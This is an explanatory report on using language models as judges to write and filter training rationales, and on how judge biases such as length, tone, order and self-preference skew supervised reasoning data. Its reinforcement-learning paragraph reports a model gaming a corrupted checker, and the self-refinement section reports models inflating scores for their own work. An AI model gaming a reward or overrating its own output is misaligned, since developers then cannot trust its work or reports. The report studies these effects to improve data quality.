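# LLM-as-a-judge labelling of training rationales: how a judge model's biases enter supervised reasoning data

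## What rationales are for and where judge models come in

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, partly on *rationales*, which are written explanations of how to get from a question to its answer. Writing rationales by hand is slow, so developers usually have one language model write them and often have another grade them, mark their errors or pick which to keep. A model that scores, compares or labels texts in place of a person is called a *judge*, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge's verdicts determine which rationales the new model learns from. If a judge passes some kinds of text more readily than their correctness warrants, the training data will contain too much of that text, and the new model may come to write and reason in the same way.

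*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example of a rationale. The question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The answer is the grocery cart. The rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before the customer pays, and a grocery cart fits that best of the five options. Rationales for hard mathematics are far longer. A *reasoning trace*, the long rationale a model produces while it solves a problem, includes false starts and second attempts, and can run to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

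### What training on rationales does to a model

The usual way to use rationales is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The model in training is the *student*. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y, r | x)

where x is the question, r the rationale, y the answer and θ the student's adjustable parameters, and the sum runs over all the examples. In practice the student reads the question, predicts the rationale and the answer one token at a time, and after each batch the training procedure shifts θ so that the tokens in the examples become more probable. Had the examples held only answers, the student would learn to give an answer with no path to it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)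 points out. With rationales it learns the path as well, and the formula puts the same weight on a token that carries the argument as on one that is only a habit of phrasing.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, measured both effects in one student. They had a large model, Kimi K3, write 40,000 rationales for predicting the main product of a chemical reaction, then fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-8B on them. The student's accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Before the training, all of its traces contained a phrase of reconsideration such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of Kimi K3's rationales did, and after the training the student's figure fell to 13%. The researchers say Kimi K3 may have expressed so few second thoughts because they asked it for concise text in a fixed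 format, or because they showed it the correct product in advance, and in either case the student picked up a side effect of how the rationales were produced.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted training rationales to test how much of the gain comes from their content and how much from their form. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 66.3% after SFT on 4,618 correct traces. Training on the same number of traces with wrong final answers still gave 63.1%. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones gave 62.0%, although replacing all of them gave only 2.7%. Shuffling or deleting all the steps did much more harm than wrong answers or 70% random digits. The average was 56.1% with the steps shuffled, about the same as before training, and 49.5% with them deleted.

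So a student model can learn the form of reasoning from texts whose details are wrong. This is a problem for anyone who filters with a judge, because a text's form is also the easiest thing for a judge to respond to without checking the content. The result is limited because the student was already fairly good at mathematics and the corrupted digits were random, so it learned no particular falsehood from them.

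Rationales can also do harm. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) collected 100 cases in which a model trained on rationales answered wrongly while one trained on bare answers did well, and attributed 57% of the errors to illogical rationales. In one case, the question was which of two people wakes up late, given that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter. The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and answered Hunter. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a student model, especially a small one, may imitate or memorise the surface of expert solutions without getting better at finding its own.

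### From self-written explanations to model judges

Datasets of hand-written rationales existed before 2022, but they took many thousands of human annotations, and Zelikman and colleagues considered it infeasible to build one for every interesting problem. Their method, STaR, started from ten worked examples. Given these examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge. The researchers kept the rationales that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the cycle with the improved model. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and removed the hint before training. The final model answered 72.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers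 alone.

STaR has no judge model. It filters rationales by whether their final answers match the answer key, but a match is weak evidence of good reasoning when random guessing among five options succeeds a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that merely asserted that the question implied the answer, and they left how to filter out bad reasoning as an open problem.

Another early experiment, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), measured the benefit of checking a rationale's reasoning as well as its answer. The researchers read a larger model's rationales on a set of date questions and marked by hand which were soundly reasoned. With training sets of equal size, student models trained on the hand-checked rationales did 5–8% better than those trained on rationales selected only for a correct final answer. When the sets were not matched in size, the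 answer-filtered rationales gave results 5–11% better, because that filter kept more examples. Checking the reasoning therefore helped only if it didn't discard too much data, and human readers could not easily do it at scale.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could be a cheaper substitute for people in comparing chatbot replies. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, on replies to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, agreement on the first part of each question fell to 66% and 63% respectively.

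This is good evidence that a model can predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether an argument is valid. In the same study, GPT-4 judged pairs of replies to ten mathematics problems, with each pair shown in both orders. The wrong solutions misled it into accepting a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, including on problems that it solved correctly when asked separately.

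### Four jobs, three formats

A model can now do four different jobs in the making of a rationale dataset, and a fault has different consequences in each.

A language model can write the rationales. This report calls such a model the *writer model*, though papers on distillation (training one model on another's output) call it the teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used the writer model QwQ-32B to build a public set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. The writer model's habits are in the data before any judge reads it.

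A judge model can give each rationale a single verdict, in which case a fault in the judge changes which rationales stay in the training data. Filtering this way does not always improve results. When Guha and colleagues had a GPT model verify mathematics answers, student models trained on the approved answers averaged 40.0% on their benchmarks, against 41.6% for those trained on a random selection of the same size. Guha and colleagues ultimately used no answer filter.

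A judge model can also label single steps of a rationale as correct or incorrect. These *step labels* can catch a flawed argument that happens to end in the right answer. Models trained to produce them are called process reward models, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) treats these models as judges applied at a finer grain. A wrong step label can cause a good rationale to be discarded over one unusual but valid step.

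Finally, a judge model can choose among several candidates for the same question. After the first round of SFT, Aneesh and colleagues sampled eight rationales per reaction from their student and kept the 47,492 that named the right product, which covered 19,668 reactions. They could check the products with a chemistry program. In fields without such a program, a judge has to choose, and when two candidates are both correct, it picks the one the student sees on some basis other than correctness.

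Several models often share these jobs. In the routine that Jin and colleagues describe as prevailing, several strong models write large pools of traces and other models filter them for difficulty and variety, often over weeks. A single model can also do all the jobs, as in the self-improving systems that Yang, Xerri and colleagues survey in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026).

The judging itself takes one of three formats, which the grapes question can illustrate. In the score format, the judge reads the question and one rationale and returns a number, say 8 out of 10. In a comparison, it reads two rationales for the grocery cart and says which is better, or declares a tie. In *reference-based grading*, it also receives a trusted answer or an expert's explanation and decides whether the rationale passes or fails against it. (A reference can accompany a score or a comparison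 as well.)

Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Scoring takes little compute, but scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model. Comparisons pick up finer differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. A reference helps most where the judge is prone to accept wrong work. In the mathematics test, telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut wrong approvals from 14 to 6 out of 20. Having it solve the problem in a separate session and then showing it that solution as the reference cut them to 3. Because GPT-4 wrote these references, they would have been wrong for any problem it could not solve.

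### What expert validation means and why developers economise on it

In human expert validation, a person qualified in the subject reads a rationale and decides whether each step is correct and whether the answer follows from the steps. This involves more than checking the answer against a key or judging which text reads better. For example, a chemist validating a rationale about a reaction has to decide whether the stated mechanism is the real one.

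Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", even though their labellers only had to compare chatbot replies. Yang and colleagues add that the cost of each further example rises as a dataset grows, because experts are few. At ten minutes per rationale, which is quick for a long trace, reading 1.2 million rationales would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred people working full time for a year. Developers therefore tend to let a judge model read everything and, if they use experts at all, have them validate a sample. Whether the experts can find the judge's mistakes from that sample depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

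### Noise and bias

A judge's errors can be random (*noise*) or systematic (*bias*). Noise is unrelated to the features of the texts being judged, while bias shifts the verdicts in a consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a model that regularly gives higher scores than human annotators do.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if, given a text's true correctness, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on the question or the text. We can therefore test for stylistic bias by checking whether the judge approves the same share of correct rationales in every style, and then doing the same for wrong ones. A judge that approves a fifth of wrong rationales in every style is inaccurate but has no stylistic bias. If it approves a fifth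 of the terse ones and half of the long ones, it is biased towards length.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent labelling errors at equal rates. They trained a small classifier to sort messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a complaint, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. With the original labels, it reached 86.9% accuracy. Changing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, and changing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When the same 20% of changes always replaced a given category with the same wrong one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Random errors partly cancel out because they contradict one another, whereas the student model learns consistent errors as if they were a rule. Each figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri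 chose the wrong categories partly using their test items, which may exaggerate the gap.

A student can also repeat its labeller's particular mistakes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a student model trained on a language model's labels to find names in text. About 80% of the names the student missed or only partly marked were in places where the labelling model had also made mistakes. Some of that overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model, so 80% is an upper limit on the share of these errors that the student inherited.

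The most dramatic results come from reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a checker rewards them and the model adjusts to earn more reward. Egashira and colleagues altered an arithmetic checker so that it also rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reduced one model's accuracy from 85.6% to 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and to 0.6% when it was "python", which led the model to write useless code. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed learning. In SFT on a finished dataset, the student can't adjust its answers to earn more reward from the judge. The judge's bias enters only once, when the data is selected, unless the developer repeats the cycle with the student's own texts, as in STaR.

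More data from the same judge reduces the effect of noise, because random errors average out, but it doesn't reduce bias, because the larger dataset is skewed in the same direction. A developer can't tell from a judge's overall error rate which of the two is present.

### An invented example

Later sections use the same invented numbers to show how a judge's bias enters the training data. A developer has 10,000 rationales. Of these, 8,000 are in a plain style that states each step outright, and 2,000 are hedged with phrases such as "this probably means" or "it seems likely that". In both styles, 70% of the rationales are correct. The judge either approves or rejects each rationale, at the following rates.

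| Style | Rationales | Share correct | Judge approves, if correct | Judge approves, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8,000 | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Hedged | 2,000 | 70% | 90% | 40% |

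## Letting a model write the reference explanations

In the invented example, the 10,000 rationales would most likely come from a writer model. The trusted explanations that a judge compares them with may also come from a model. To get a trusted explanation this way, a developer can ask the model to solve the problem and explain its solution, give it the answer and ask for an explanation, or have it criticise and revise its own draft.

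### Solving the problem and explaining the solution

In the simplest routine, which is also STaR's first step, the writer model sees only the question, as the student will, and the developer keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer. This produces nothing for problems the writer can't solve, and it keeps rationales that reach the correct answer by luck. More attempts can let more of these lucky guesses through. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled rationales with more randomness to cover more questions, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became much more common, and the models trained on them did worse.

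Good writing does not indicate that a rationale is sound. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that when models labelled classroom conversations, their wrong rationales were often fluent and grammatically complex. The wording of the rationales still helped a trained classifier find the errors, with an F1 score of about 0.83 (1 would mean it caught every error and raised no false alarms).

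### Explaining a known answer

In STaR's *rationalisation* step, GPT-J explained the correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This step extends a dataset to problems that the model can't solve on its own. The model is given the answer y as well as the question x, so it draws its rationale r from p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | x). Rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on everyday-knowledge questions, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on school mathematics problems.

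The danger is that the model can write an argument for any answer. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that he was at the train station, the answer it had been given as a hint. This error is easy to spot. A more capable model would have written a plausible case for the train station, and it could do the same if the hint were wrong.

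In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) measured how readily models explain whatever label they are given. They used 500 pairs of statements, where the task is to decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. They asked four models to explain each possible label in turn, and let them decline if a label had no reasonable justification. Three models explained all three labels for essentially every pair, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels. Four human experts together explained 1.76 labels per pair. Some pairs allow more than one reading, but the experts' figure suggests that few support all three labels.

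The same models then rated the validity of their explanations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings averaged 0.85 when it read its explanations one at a time, and 0.65 when it read all of its explanations for a pair together. So a developer who wants a model to check an argument for a given answer should also show it the arguments for the other answers.

Even when the given answer is right, a rationale written backwards from it may teach badly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured a trace's dependence on the answer in three ways. *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace, leaving out words already in the question. *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once a model has read the trace. *Trajectory anchoring*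 is how much the visible answer reduces the writer's uncertainty about each next token:

A = (1/n) Σ [H(rₜ | x, r₍<t₎) − H(rₜ | x, y, r₍<t₎)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the trace, rₜ is the token at position t, r₍<t₎ is everything before it, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A high value means that the answer influenced the writing throughout, even if the trace never mentions it.

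In Peng and colleagues' tests, telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end lowered the lexical score slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised the trajectory score from 47.5 to 52.5. They attribute the rise to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear think of one. Having the writer first outline the steps without results, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill in the outline worked better. This lowered all three scores, with trajectory anchoring falling to 33.3.

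They also trained students on traces for 100,000 chatbot questions. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary traces written from the answer, and to 44.2 with the best version of the outline method. That drop overstates the harm from showing the answer, since the training questions contained little competition mathematics and every version of the data lowered the score. A fairer comparison used 16,000 questions and a benchmark of open-ended chat requests. Students scored 45.2 with traces written without the answer, 44.0 with traces written from it, and 48.2 with the outline method, so showing the answer did little harm there and the outline method more than offset it.

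*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found another reason not to reject the method outright. It compared rationales that the same model wrote with and without the correct label, in cases where the model could find the label unaided. Their average similarity in meaning was 91.6%, which suggests that the label changes little when the model would have reached it anyway. However, the comparison leaves out the cases the model would have got wrong, which are the ones STaR uses rationalisation for. A developer could therefore record which answers the model reached by itself and send more of the others to experts.

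### Do explanations follow the label or the evidence?

Judge models also write explanations, which developers can use as reference texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether such explanations depend on the texts being judged or on labels attached to them. Five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better. The labels named a summary's supposed author, either a language model or an older program that extracts sentences. Depending on the experimental condition, the judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or uninformative but official-looking badges.

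The explanations changed a great deal when the labels did, even where the verdict stayed the same. On a scale where 0 means identical, their distance from the explanations written without labels was about 0.75 to 0.81. By the formula used, anything above 0.5 means that the numerical representations of two texts point in opposing directions, which would be odd for two explanations of the same verdict, so the size of this figure deserves caution. The new wording favoured the same summary as the label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in no more than about 10% for the other three judges.

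When Tapwal and colleagues showed judges summaries with swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. Asking them to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference. The rate fell to 5–22% when the judges had to write notes quoting the texts and then score from those notes alone, without altering them.

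Part of that stability came from ties. Without labels, judges using the fixed notes declared a tie in 82–94% of cases. That is reasonable for two paraphrases, but it is little evidence of how they would handle summaries of unequal quality. The experiment also has no confidence intervals, and a label naming an author differs from one giving the answer to a problem. Still, it suggests that having the writer collect its evidence before it sees the answer would be an easy precaution for reference explanations.

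### Revising a draft after self-criticism

In *self-refinement*, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly lists its faults and rewrites it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in six models that newer ones have long since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The tasks were translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing a text that included about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. The procedure accepted a revision only if the model scored it above the previous version.

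They defined two statistics of self-bias. The first is the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the true score:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, in which a few large errors in one direction cancel many small ones in the other. The second statistic, *distance skewness*, measures this. If xᵢ is the model's error on text i, it is

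dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

with both sums running over all pairs of texts. It is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 when every error is the same size and in the same direction.

For three of the models, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

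| Model | Bias before | Bias after 10 rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The human scores did not measurably improve in any of the three, so the bias rose because the models scored their own work higher. In one case, the Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, the translation still referred to rats and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to a perfect 0. The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure.

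Some of this follows from the rule for accepting revisions. If a model's scores contain random errors, a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions tends to keep those the model overrated. The same happens when a model picks the best of several drafts. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose the best of 32 by its own scores.

Outside feedback helped. When Xu and colleagues replaced the self-criticism with a separate program that compared each draft with a human translation and marked the errors, quality rose from round to round. Larger models also did better: the bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller versions kept getting worse. Current models are far more capable, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to them. A developer can test for the problem by having someone who doesn't know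 which is which compare first drafts with final ones. (Whether a model also favours its own text when grading it against other models' work is a separate question, self-preference in grading.)

### Dropping traces that disagree with the label

Developers often drop traces whose final answer differs from the dataset's label, however they obtain them. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step about whether a document supported a claim, using 30,400 examples from nine datasets. They kept the 24,100 traces whose verdict matched the label and did not analyse the disagreements, which were about 21% of the examples. They checked 100 traces by hand and trained a one-billion-parameter student model on the traces.

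GPT-4o-mini was wrong in some of those 6,300 traces, but the label must have been wrong in others. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that 117 of 1,749 fact-checking examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) manually checked cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the labels in AggreFact, one of the sources of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, and concluded that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong.

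If 6.7% of the 30,400 labels were wrong, about 2,000 examples were mislabelled. Each example has only two possible verdicts, so when GPT-4o-mini judged a mislabelled one correctly, it disagreed with the label and the filter removed a sound argument. When it gave the same wrong verdict as the label, the filter kept the argument for that verdict and the student learned from it. In the extreme case where GPT-4o-mini was right about all 2,000, nearly a third of the discarded traces would have been correct.

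The filter also changes which kinds of reasoning the student sees. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most of the remaining traces matched the claim to a passage in the document, and few checked it step by step. They attribute this to the datasets. But they counted after filtering, which had already removed any claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong because they needed several steps. On general claims, their student's most common errors were approving a claim because it shared words with the document and failing to combine information from several sentences. Training on traces that mostly match text could produce such errors, though a model this small might make them anyway.

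Even a trace with a wrong verdict can be partly useful. In misinformation detection, *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) found that some steps in such traces pointed towards the right answer, while many traces with correct verdicts contained unnecessary steps or lacked necessary ones. Having an expert review the disagreements would cost more than deleting them, but a developer is most likely to find wrong labels among them.

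### Checking whether the trace leads to the answer

In one trace, Rao and Callison-Burch's student model reaches the right verdict through muddled reasoning. The claim is that water boils at 100 °C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212 °F. The model first writes that 100 °C is equivalent to 100 °F, then that it equals 212 °F.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used a stricter test on traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for legal questions. They took the questions and answers from court documents. The model they were about to train read each question together with its trace, and had up to K attempts to produce the answer. They kept the trace if any attempt matched the court's answer:

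keep (x, r, y) if, for some k ≤ K, ŷₖ = y, where ŷₖ is drawn from p_θ(· | x, r)

This removes traces that the target model can't follow or that lead it to a different conclusion. The final training set for Chinese statutory law had 2.73 million examples.

Passing the test doesn't show that the trace was needed. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.96 at naming the criminal charge on one of the benchmarks, so it could often pass without the trace. A trace that states the answer in its last line also passes, since the model only has to copy the answer. Repeated attempts make the test easier. If a model gets K independent attempts and has probability p of being right on each, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 94% chance of passing in four attempts.

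The test also doesn't check the law, so a trace can pass while citing a statute that doesn't exist, as long as it reaches the court's decision. After training on the filtered traces, Hu and colleagues' student scored only 0.542 on a measure of how often its citations matched a real provision in name, number and wording. The student may have invented some statutes without seeing invented ones in its training data, but the filter clearly didn't ensure accurate citation. The test also rejects a sound argument for a different outcome when the court's recorded answer is wrong, because it uses that answer as its standard.

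One improvement would be to give the model the same number of attempts without the trace and measure how much the trace raises its success rate. Even a large rise would be ambiguous, because it is close to what Peng and colleagues measure as probabilistic anchoring, and they treat a very high value as a sign that the trace has covertly included the answer. Someone still has to check the steps to see whether the trace makes a good argument or only gives the answer away.

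## Testing a judge for preferences unrelated to correctness

Before using a judge model to check the steps of a rationale, the developer should find out which features other than correctness affect its verdicts. To do this, the developer changes one feature of a text, such as its length, while keeping the content the same, and counts how often the verdict changes. Researchers use a similar method to test employers for bias when they send them the same CV under different names.

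A gap in approval rates doesn't prove that a judge favours hedging. In the invented example, the judge approves 90% of the correct hedged rationales and 80% of the correct plain ones, but the hedged ones might also be longer or answer easier questions. The developer could remove only the hedges from the 1,400 correct hedged rationales and run the judge again. Approvals will fall from 1,260 to about 1,120 if the hedges explain the whole gap, and stay at 1,260 if they explain none of it.

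### Changing one feature and counting the changed verdicts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test in a procedure called CALM. In most of its tests, a judge compares two answers to a question and gives a verdict, yᵢ for pair i. Another language model then alters one answer, for instance by lengthening it without adding information or by inserting an invented citation, and the judge gives a second verdict, ŷᵢ. Some tests alter the judge's instructions instead, for instance by adding that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. The *robustness rate* is the share of the n verdicts that stay the same:

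RR = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't.

The judge also repeats each comparison with nothing altered, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. The *consistency rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same, and the robustness rate is easy to misread without it. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts in the test with invented citations, but it changed 14.4% when it repeated the unaltered comparison. An older ChatGPT model changed 33.8% with the citations and 9.4% on repetition, so the citations clearly affected it.

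CALM covers 12 types of bias. Nine concern order, length, authority, majority opinion, emotional tone, irrelevant details, the names of well-known models, the author's social group, and whether the judge wrote the answer itself. The other three concern flawed reasoning, whether the judge solves the question first, and whether it is told that an answer has been revised.

Some of the tests used worked answers to 500 mathematics and science questions, which are close to rationales. Across six judges, all from 2024 or earlier, lengthening an answer changed 2–12% of the verdicts and giving it an emotional tone changed 20–35%, while judging the same answers again changed at most 3%. The judges mostly decided against the emotional versions. Other tests used pairs of answers from preference datasets, which include role-play and programming requests. Swapping the order of these pairs changed 17–43%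 of the verdicts, compared with 7–14% when the judges saw the same order again. Ye and colleagues suggest that the mathematics and science answers differed more in quality, so bias was less likely to change the verdict. If so, bias should affect verdicts most when a judge chooses between two rationales of similar quality.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to counting every wrong verdict as bias. A judge that accepts that the square root of 36 is 7, "because" 7 times 7 is 36, has failed to notice a mistake, and no irrelevant feature led it astray. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, therefore starts from verdicts that the judge gets right. It uses pairs of answers to general instructions for which people have recorded which answer is better. For most biases, a language model adds the feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one.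 A stronger model then discards pairs in which the better answer no longer seems better. The *bias sensitivity rate* is

BSR = (verdicts right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the change)

The table shows the rates, in per cent, for the four strongest general models tested and for two weaker judges. The last column covers all 12 of the benchmark's bias types, a slightly different list from CALM's.

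| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Formatting | Confident tone | Order | All 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

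The strongest models have similar totals but different weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were equally accurate on the unaltered pairs, at about 84%, but length misled o4-mini almost three times as often as it misled Claude. A developer whose rationales vary mainly in length would learn little from either model's accuracy or total. Prometheus-7B had the highest, and so the worst, total at 42.4%, even though it was trained specifically for judging.

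These rates overstate the harm, particularly for the better judges, because they count only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. After the alterations, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. JudgeBiasBench has no repeat run like CALM's, so some of the changed verdicts may be noise.

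The benchmark's tone test checks whether a judge prefers confident text, which is the opposite of the invented judge's preference for hedges. A developer should test for both preferences, because safety training could make a judge favour cautious text (see the next section).

### Telling self-preference from a better answer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text like its own, higher than the text's quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer does not measure this, because a strong model's answer may be better.

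*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares chat answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen chose its own answers in 52.3% of cases, and Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's in 50.0%. The combined verdict of three other models favoured Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases. By that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although comparing its verdicts with Llama's alone makes it look mildly biased towards them. The standard is imperfect, as the three models' verdict matched people's on 74 of 100 pairs in a separate check.

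Another option is to use people's votes as the standard. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with chatbot conversations in which a person had chosen between two models' answers. They define bias as the difference between two probabilities:

Bias = P(judge picks its own answer | the person preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | the person preferred that one)

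GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Its bias, the difference between these rates, was 0.52, the highest of eight models. In one case, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave the list. The human rater preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. Both lists were fine, so the disagreement was about style, and a case like this can't show that GPT-4 approved an incorrect answer.

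Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers instead. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers then took only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures for each judge:

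Justified share = (times it chose its own answer and was right) / (times it chose its own answer)

Unjustified rate = (times it chose its own answer when only the other was right) / (times only the other was right)

They call these the legitimate self-preference ratio and the harmful self-preference propensity. The two have different denominators, so both can be high at once, as they were for the two strongest judges.

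| Judge | Task | Justified share | Unjustified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Programming | 81.0% | 44.1% |

The objection is largely correct, because when these models chose their own answers, those answers were usually right. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But when Qwen2.5-72B had made a mistake in mathematics and the other model had not, it usually chose its own wrong solution. The justified share is high mainly because such cases were rare. It would be lower on problems that the judge often gets wrong, which are the ones where a developer most needs a filter.

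The 86.2% figure is an average of seven rates, one for each rival model, and is less precise than it looks. Five of the rates are exactly 100%, while the other two are 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small, which suggests that some of the rates rest on very few cases. Llama-3.3-70B's much lower rate in mathematics shows that not every strong model behaves like Qwen2.5-72B.

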